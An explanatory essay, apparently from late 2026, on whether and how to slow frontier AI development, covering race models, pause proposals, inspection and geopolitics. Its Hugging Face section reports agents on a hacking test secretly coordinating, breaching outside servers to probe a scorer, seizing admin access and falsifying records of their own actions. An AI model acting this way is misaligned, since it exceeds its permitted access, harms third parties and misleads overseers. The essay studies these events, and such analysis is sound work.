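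Outside reviewers have not settled the matter. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its position on automated research. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. Anthropic later gave METR much more access. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. Researchers on both sides remained very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned in *When AI Builds AI* that it may be hard to detect an extreme acceleration or to rule one out in advance.

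There is good evidence that AI does more of the work, but much weaker evidence about how much this speeds up progress. The concern about mistakes does not depend entirely on speed, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. The easiest way to remove it is to let AI review the code too. A flaw in one model could then affect both the next model and the checks on it.

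### What happened at Hugging Face?

In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a short string of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. Some tasks were impossible because the software could not be broken in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from those 198.

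OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test, and their written reasoning indicates that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days trying to get round this check, and some ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test never included the check, so the effort did not improve their scores.

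METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to find answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents looking up answers, although it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. The difference matters because hiding the answers would not deter an agent looking for information about the scorer. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

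The incident shows that AI agents can cause a serious security breach without anyone, human or machine, setting out to do harm. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. OpenAI traced part of the problem to training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. Its staff had also missed chances to stop the breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the open internet, and the evaluation continued after an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

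The case does not show that the agents were hostile. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on METR's investigation, reported in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of it came from a research model OpenAI had never released. OpenAI was running the agents with weaker safeguards than its public products, on a test with instructions to hack. The case is therefore good evidence of what capable agents can do when safeguards are weak, but not of how often an ordinary customer's agent would behave this way.

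OpenAI confined the investigation to a short period and excluded the question of whether its safeguards worked. Three investigators spent six days on site with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only in small tests that were easy to notice. METR also said that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some of its editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

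Amodei is more worried about the next incident. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast assumes that capabilities improve quickly while alignment and defences do not. That assumption may be wrong, since OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its agents and put more compute into monitoring them. But Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

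### Does rivalry make companies careless?

Suppose two companies could each spend another three months testing a new model. If both do, neither loses ground, but if only one does, it loses some customers to the other. Each company may then skip the extra tests, even though both would prefer that both ran them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list this kind of competitive pressure among the factors that make every AI risk worse.

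The direct evidence is mixed. Grey and Segerie cite grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven AI companies in summer 2025 for their plans to manage extreme risks. Anthropic did best with a D, and five companies failed. The grades are more than a year old and come from the organisation behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. They suggest poor preparation but do not prove that competition caused it. The Hugging Face attack is not a clear example either. The people who handled OpenAI's security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of what a different team had seen in May, and that failure could occur in a company with no competitors.

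Competition can also reward caution, because customers do not want agents that break into other people's systems. Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The company had gone public only eleven days earlier, so commercial pressure evidently leaves some room for caution. But six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic has argued that if one laboratory paused alone for longer, it would only change who leads. Clark reported in his newsletter that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies made a related point when they asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

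### Would people use the time well?

Amodei thinks the proposals to pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have done much with the time. Models at the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can now learn enough from models that an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom favours a late pause for a similar reason, but he would hold back a finished AGI, whereas Amodei wants to slow down before models reach that level.

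An obvious objection to slowing down is that companies might waste the time, or spend it on capabilities under another name. Companies can also sometimes get more safety research without slowing down. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure is conservative, because Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training. Even so, raising the share to 12% would give safety researchers as much compute in one year as they would otherwise get in two, and leave 88% for everything else.

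Other work takes time no matter how much a company spends. Long experiments cannot finish early, and legislatures need months or years to debate a law. Anthropic's delay adds both time and effort. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, UA.News reported. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These steps suggest it is using the time, although the number of repairs does not measure how much safer the next model will be.

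The result can be judged by the strictest threshold in the previous section, a fall in extinction risk of 0.73 percentage points per year of delay. By that standard, a worldwide delay of six weeks would need to reduce the risk by about 0.08 points. Anthropic's delay needs to reduce it by less, because it does not slow anyone else down.

### Pacing, pausing and prohibiting

People who want a slowdown disagree about how far it should go.

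| Position | What developers would do | When they could go further |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Keep building, but raise capabilities more slowly | When evaluators confirm that the safeguards are adequate |
| Conditional pause | Stop specified work when a danger sign appears | When they have dealt with the danger |
| Prohibition | Not build superintelligence | After scientific and public agreement, or not in the foreseeable future |

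The pacing Amodei proposes would not halt training or technical progress. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes a more conditional version. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to create severe risks, and at what level. If a company passed that level, incentives would push it to shift people and compute towards safety or towards spreading the benefits of existing AI. Anthropic's postponed training run resembles a conditional pause, since Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's second essay also proposed a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

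The Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Hinton and Bengio were among the signatories. The proposed prohibition did not cover existing chatbots or specialised medical AI. The statement did not specify how a regulator would recognise a prohibited project, which would be difficult because nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence.

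Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the most uncompromising case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers adjust an AI's weights until it behaves well in training, without designing its goals, and that many different goals could produce that behaviour. A superintelligence would have options that never arose in training, and might then pursue something its makers never wanted. If it was powerful enough to defeat humanity, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. They think a year or two of extra work with current methods is not enough, so they want an international ban.

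OpenAI's findings give some support to the claim about training, since its agents had learned to cheat and to communicate in ways nobody intended. The findings do not support the authors' confidence that everyone would die. The authors disagree with Amodei mainly over whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones. If they do, developers can learn from a series of survivable failures, but if not, good behaviour in today's models is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

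Another argument for prohibition does not depend on misalignment. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #197* that even an obedient superintelligence would create very strong pressure to hand over the future to AI, because every known alternative would look worse. He thinks it makes no sense to keep trying to build one without a good plan for that situation. This argument applies to OpenAI and Anthropic even if their alignment research succeeds.

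### Would a pause lead to a sudden jump?

Critics of a pause warn of an "overhang", a stock of chips and methods that builds up while large training runs are on hold. If the compute used in the largest run normally grows fourfold each year, and factories keep making chips during a two-year pause, the first run after the pause could use 16 times as much compute as the last run before it. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same size at about the same date, and would have had a model of intermediate size to study on the way.

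Developers are therefore unlikely to catch up completely after a pause. Investors buy fewer chips if the chips can't be used to train better models, and some improvements in method come only from experience with large runs. Anthropic's delay is a small example. Amodei acknowledged that the company's continuing smaller-scale research will offset some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. Rules could also limit how fast companies scale up afterwards. If the fourfold annual limit still applied when training resumed, developers would reach the 16-fold run two years later than without a pause.

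The objection is therefore strongest against a pause that stops only large training runs and then ends all at once. It applies less to pacing, because developers still build the intermediate models, and less to limits on hardware, such as the slower growth of data centres that Buterin favours. A long prohibition would be the hardest to enforce, since cheaper chips and better methods would let more and more groups break it. That is why Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring of advanced chips as well as a ban on training.

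### Are the risks too speculative?

Experts disagree about how great the danger is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and about thirty governments backed, some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI and others consider it likely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", are among the sceptics.

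Sienicki and Sienicki explain why evidence about current systems cannot settle the dispute. For a dangerous AI process to end in extinction, it would have to cause real damage, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it, become a catastrophe for civilisation and then prevent recovery. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. If there are six steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of 1.6%. At 80% for each step, the probability is 26%. Other routes to disaster would add to the total, but modest differences over each step can produce a very large disagreement about the outcome.

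The size of the risk matters a great deal to someone who counts only people now alive. If AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would have to remove almost half of a 1.6% risk to be worthwhile, but only about a thirty-sixth of a 26% risk. Someone who gives full weight to future generations would accept the delay in either case if it reduced the risk at all. The benefits of speed are speculative too, since nobody has shown that superintelligence could abolish death.

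The case for slowing down to prevent lesser disasters requires fewer assumptions. A botnet that shut down hospitals and banks would do enormous harm even if they later recovered, and the Hugging Face attack has already shown that agents can coordinate a break-in. This risk is enough to justify holding back a particular model until its developer can contain it. A worldwide ban lasting decades would delay cures and other benefits, so only a much larger danger would justify it.

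## How would a slowdown work, and would rivals keep to it?

A developer that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals, so most slowdown plans are about getting several developers, and eventually several countries, to slow down together.

### Why is it hard to slow down alone?

Suppose two developers are racing to build the first very powerful AI, and each can either wait for more safety work or hurry. A developer that waits has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and one that hurries has a 30% chance. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one hurries, it wins 80% of the time. A safe win is worth 100 points, while a disaster or a rival's win is worth nothing. These illustrative numbers give the following average scores.

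| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 47.5, B 47.5 | A 19, B 56 |
| A hurries | A 56, B 19 | A 35, B 35 |

Whatever B does, A scores more by hurrying (56 instead of 47.5 if B waits, and 35 instead of 19 if B hurries). The same is true for B. So both hurry, which raises the chance of a disaster from 5% to 30%, and each scores 35 instead of the 47.5 they would have scored if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

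The outcome changes if the developers are less averse to losing. Suppose each values a safe win by its rival at 50 points, because it would also benefit from the cures and cheap energy that followed.

| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 71.25, B 71.25 | A 47, B 65.5 |
| A hurries | A 65.5, B 47 | A 52.5, B 52.5 |

Now A does best by waiting if B waits, and by hurrying if B hurries. Nobody has to force these developers to wait, but each needs to believe that the other will. With these numbers, A should wait if it thinks B is at least 49% likely to wait.

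### What makes a race more dangerous?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a race with any number of teams, each of which can choose how careful to be. A team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score in the race is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as in the first table above. The second table corresponds to e = 0.5.

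The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Take the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. These effects balance at

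s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Applying the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with μ = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
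| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, the danger increases with the number of teams, the hostility between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about each other's capabilities. Teams that know they are weak cut their safety to stay in the race. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of hostility. The leader is therefore less careful when a rival is close behind.

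Adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability. Under these conditions, a weak team rarely wins by taking risks, and more competitors make such a win even rarer. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can respond to one another. It also assumes that safety always slows development. Its result about information covers only what companies know about each other's capability. A company may cut corners if it learns that a rival has nearly caught up, but it may feel able to test carefully if it learns that the rival is doing so. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust rivals need to reach any agreement.

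### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

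Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was the prisoner's dilemma. In its new policy, it argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company was moving to more flexible responses instead of binding itself in advance.

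The argument is sound if rivals would carry on and be less careful. But every company can make it, and if each believes it is the most responsible developer, none will pause. The change also made Anthropic's later promises less convincing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments that seem reasonable to itself. Rivals deciding whether to trust a new commitment to slow down will remember that Anthropic withdrew an earlier one when it became hard to keep.

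Still, the old policy influenced other companies. Mowshowitz credits it with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks, and with giving lawmakers in California and New York an idea they put into law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way good practices spread. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then often become more interested in it. This seems to work for practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a framework. A long pause would hurt a company far more than losing a few recruits, so it would need stronger pressure.

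### Should a company stop anyway?

In autumn 2026, people worried about AI argued over a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Its supporters want careful companies to stop without waiting for their rivals, and worried employees to resign and warn the public. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, he thinks the best hope is that the leading companies care about alignment, so persuading them and their best researchers to leave the field would be a mistake.

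Under Alexander's fallback plan, careful companies would build as long a lead as possible, then use it to work on safety before releasing their most powerful AI. The race model supports using a lead this way, since a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. But a company has to race to get the lead, and its rivals will respond. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that in practice this plan is the same as that of people who openly want American dominance. Both groups think powerful AI is dangerous, see themselves as the good side and conclude that they should build it first.

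In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) also opposes SURA. He argues that companies need a lead and some market power before they can afford costly safety measures, and that if the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, a company that advertises for software engineers in his newsletter, sponsored the piece, though Decker says this did not affect his views.

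His objection works best against a pause with no end date. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a conditional one. A leading company would stop research on capabilities, define for itself what that covers and move its staff to alignment and product work. If its rivals did not follow, it would resume training, having lost some of its lead but not necessarily all of it. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were going to follow, and companies rarely act on that sort of evidence.

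### What does Amodei propose?

In September, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

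Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI then made a similar commitment. On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A speed limit would keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement, and developers could not pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

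Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed letting the government block dangerous deployments. The November proposal would also let the government block training and internal use. This matters for recursive self-improvement because an unreleased model can help build its successor. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

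The speed limit is the most specific part of the plan. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make later models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait. Testers would have time to find problems before the model could pass them on to the next one. Meanwhile, the company could use the model for other work.

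A wait of this kind delays progress by less than its full length each time, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed AI scenarios. If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research.

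Lifland supports Amodei's requirements for risk assessments, testing and evaluators, but doubts that blocking models until their safeguards improve is the best way to control the pace of AI development. He would rather cap the compute a company may use for AI research and development. Counting chips is easier than judging whether safeguards are good enough, though an inspector would still have to know what the chips were doing.

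Zvi Mowshowitz worries that the requirements could be ineffective. He expects that a company like Meta or xAI could technically comply with a risk-assessment rule by submitting a report from which an inspector would learn little. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. A regulator with the power to block models would help, provided its staff could tell a careful assessment from a superficial one.

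### How would OpenAI limit superintelligence?

Altman and Brockman's proposal for OpenAI, published the same day, starts from a different worry, that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is far beyond their understanding. The limits they want could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. To pass the first capability threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

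OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. At one in five, its perplexity is 5, so a lower number is better. Perplexity is useful because it changes smoothly as models improve and, unlike many AI tests, doesn't run out of hard questions.

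Perplexity is much less suitable for comparing AI with people. Language models could predict the next word better than people while still being far worse than them at most intellectual work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, Diario TI reported. OpenAI calculates its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The company wants to use other evaluations as well, but has not specified which ones or how much weight it would give them.

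Altman and Brockman do not propose where to put the first limit, who would verify it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea". Amodei's plan has more detail, but he welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common one. The two plans could fit together, with a shared measure used to determine when a model needs checking and a regulator deciding whether it passes.

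The race model suggests that publishing the scores could lead a laboratory to cut its precautions when it sees a rival's perplexity approaching its own. Independent checks showing that the rival is keeping to the same safeguards could offset this, so the scores would be safer to publish alongside such checks.

### What have the companies actually done?

Both companies had already slowed some of their work voluntarily by the time they published these proposals.

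| Company | What it did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September | Its less capable models |
| OpenAI | Halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Models already on sale |
| Anthropic | Delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic | Promised a 14-day wait before a new frontier model works on the capabilities of later ones | Older models, and other uses of the new one |

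OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company later said its September pause had really hurt it competitively, but gave no figure. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Holding back a release protects customers and the public from a faulty product, but a company can still use an unreleased model in its own research.

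Anthropic's 14-day promise, which the company describes as an experiment, is the only one of these measures that directly limits the use of AI to improve AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if an AI that people could not stop were six generations of Claude away, six 14-day waits would delay it by at most 84 days. On the same generous assumption, six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

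Lifland expects the 14-day wait to achieve less than Häggström allows. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid improvement, the wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He puts the effect of the six-week training delay, during which other research continues, at just two or three days, although he suspects his model underestimates it slightly. The 14-day wait may be more useful as practice, because Anthropic has to work out which tasks count as improving capabilities and how to keep a model away from them.

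### How could anyone check?

A developer's promise to slow down reassures rivals only if they can check whether the developer is keeping it. In the first payoff table, two completely hostile developers each gain 8.5 points by breaking an agreement to wait. If an inspector catches the breach early enough for the other developer to hurry too, the cheat scores 35 instead of 56. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the inspector catches slightly more than 40% of attempts. Inspection can therefore work without catching every breach, but it has to be quick, because the other side can't respond once the race is over.

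The evidence an inspector needs depends on the rule. For a delayed training run, records of chip and electricity use would provide much of the evidence. For a waiting period, the inspector would need logs of which model worked on which project, and a way to separate capabilities research from safety research and ordinary product work, even though much of this work overlaps. A company could also avoid the wait by describing a new model as a minor improvement.

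Amodei relies on embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while the evaluators now working at AI companies are there by invitation. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not provided everything an employee would see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment show how this can limit what outsiders learn.

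Relying on the companies' own disclosures would be worse. According to KTVU's chronology, Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026. Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. An evaluator with employee-level access and permission to report incidents might have made it public four months earlier.

Evaluators could also help enforce a limit on risk itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of requiring companies to incur less than a 1% existential risk per month. The group considers such a limit ideal, but hard to prepare and to carry out competently. A company that stayed right at the limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. Independent assessors would disagree about the number, since there are no past AI-caused extinctions from which to estimate a rate. For the time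 being, inspectors can check chips, logs and security much more reliably than estimates of existential risk.

Inspection tools take time to develop, so there is a case for starting before anyone has decided to slow down. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend that the American government take inexpensive steps now to make pacing possible later. The AI company employees who petitioned the government made a similar request. If the risks turn out to be smaller than the companies expect, the government will have lost little.

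### Why does competition law matter?

A joint slowdown requires competitors to agree to hold back their products, which the law tries to prevent in most markets. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products, and both companies could save money without either falling behind the other.

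Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society said that price competition led to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court would not accept the argument that competition itself was unsafe. There is also reason to be suspicious of industries that cooperate on safety. In 1969 the American government accused the big car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled.

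Some forms of cooperation carry more legal risk than others. Companies can lobby together for a law, and each can decide on its own to slow down. Developing common tests is usually easier to defend than agreeing on when to release products. But a conditional pause, in which a company publicly offers to pause if a rival does, could look like an invitation to collude. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

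This gives his plan an advantage over OpenAI's. When a law imposes a waiting period on every frontier developer, they don't need to make a deal with each other. Limits agreed among laboratories would be more exposed to legal challenge, unless Congress or the competition authorities granted an exemption. An exemption would need conditions, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI could easily move on to discussing prices.

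### Would China take the lead?

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks democracies must not allow authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead American companies are and how much of that lead a slowdown would use up. Comparisons of the best American and Chinese models have usually found a gap of months rather than years. Lifland estimates what share of a six-month or twelve-month lead each measure would use up if Chinese developers did not slow down at all.

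| Measure | Delay | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| 14-day wait, up to the automation of AI research | 2 weeks | 8% | 4% |
| 60–90 day wait, up to the automation of AI research | 2 months | 33% | 17% |
| 60–90 day wait, up to the automation of most white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 58–83% | 29–42% |
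| Complete one-year pause | 12 months | 200% | 100% |

The objection about China is therefore very weak against what Anthropic has done so far, moderately strong against the proposed waiting period, and strong against a long pause by the United States alone. The table probably overstates the loss somewhat, because Chinese developers learn from American models and published methods, and would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. Amodei also wants to keep restrictions on advanced chips and to stop foreign companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. These measures could lengthen the American lead while companies use part of it to work on safety.

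Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and would go further. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, much longer than any lead could last. He concludes that the United States should pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume development, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei appears more confident that a slowdown within the United States would be enough.

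An agreement would avoid much of this trade-off. The payoff tables apply to governments too, and even two completely hostile states score 47.5 each if both wait and 35 if both hurry. Both would benefit from a lower risk of losing control of AI, wherever the accident began. An analysis of Anthropic's proposals from Fudan University in Shanghai makes a similar argument and calls the participation of both countries essential. It also describes the company's emphasis on safety as a way to strengthen its market position, so Chinese officials may well be wary of a plan that comes from an American company.

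Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes such an agreement, centred on a joint regulatory regime with China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the American government in the scenario makes only good choices, while other countries act naturally and sometimes try to thwart it. The scenario shows what a deal might contain, but it is not evidence that governments will make one. Even supporters of a global pause say they still need technology to verify it. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

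The two countries might also disagree about the terms. An agreement that froze capabilities at their present levels would preserve the American lead, so China would have reason to refuse it. If each country could build up to the same fixed limit, China could catch up, which would worry the United States. The United States also wants to keep chip restrictions during any slowdown, while China may want them eased in return for accepting inspectors. So far, the two governments have agreed only to a channel for reporting incidents and to further talks.

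The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown even without China, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Since then, OpenAI has paused some training and withheld a model, and Anthropic has postponed a training run, so he was wrong about small, voluntary delays by individual companies. Nobody has yet tested whether a company or a country would accept a delay long enough to make it lose the lead.

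## Is powerful AI safer in the hands of a few?

Having fewer developers makes a slowdown easier to enforce. Another argument for concentration, unrelated to speed, is that if many people can each release something dangerous, it takes only one incautious person to release it.

### One mistaken actor is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

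In the model, every actor wants to go ahead only if the result would be good for everyone. Nobody knows the true value of the action, so each makes an estimate that contains a random error. When the action is in fact harmful, an actor goes ahead only if the error is large enough to make it look beneficial. Call the chance of this p. If n actors judge independently, the chance that all of them get it right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

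1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each actor independently has a 5% chance of misjudging, the chance that at least one does is 22.6% with five actors and 92.3% with fifty, even if all of them mean well.

The formula assumes that the actors' errors are independent. But AI developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and use similar tests, so they will often be wrong together. Suppose instead that all the actors share a single judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half.

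| Who decides | Independent errors | Shared judgement half the time | Shared judgement always |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 22.6% | 13.8% | 5% |
| Any one of fifty | 92.3% | 48.7% | 5% |
| A majority of five | 0.1% | 2.6% | 5% |

Correlation between developers' mistakes weakens the argument for having few actors. If developers always made the same mistakes, fifty would be no more dangerous than one. Correlation also makes voting less useful, since a vote cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes.

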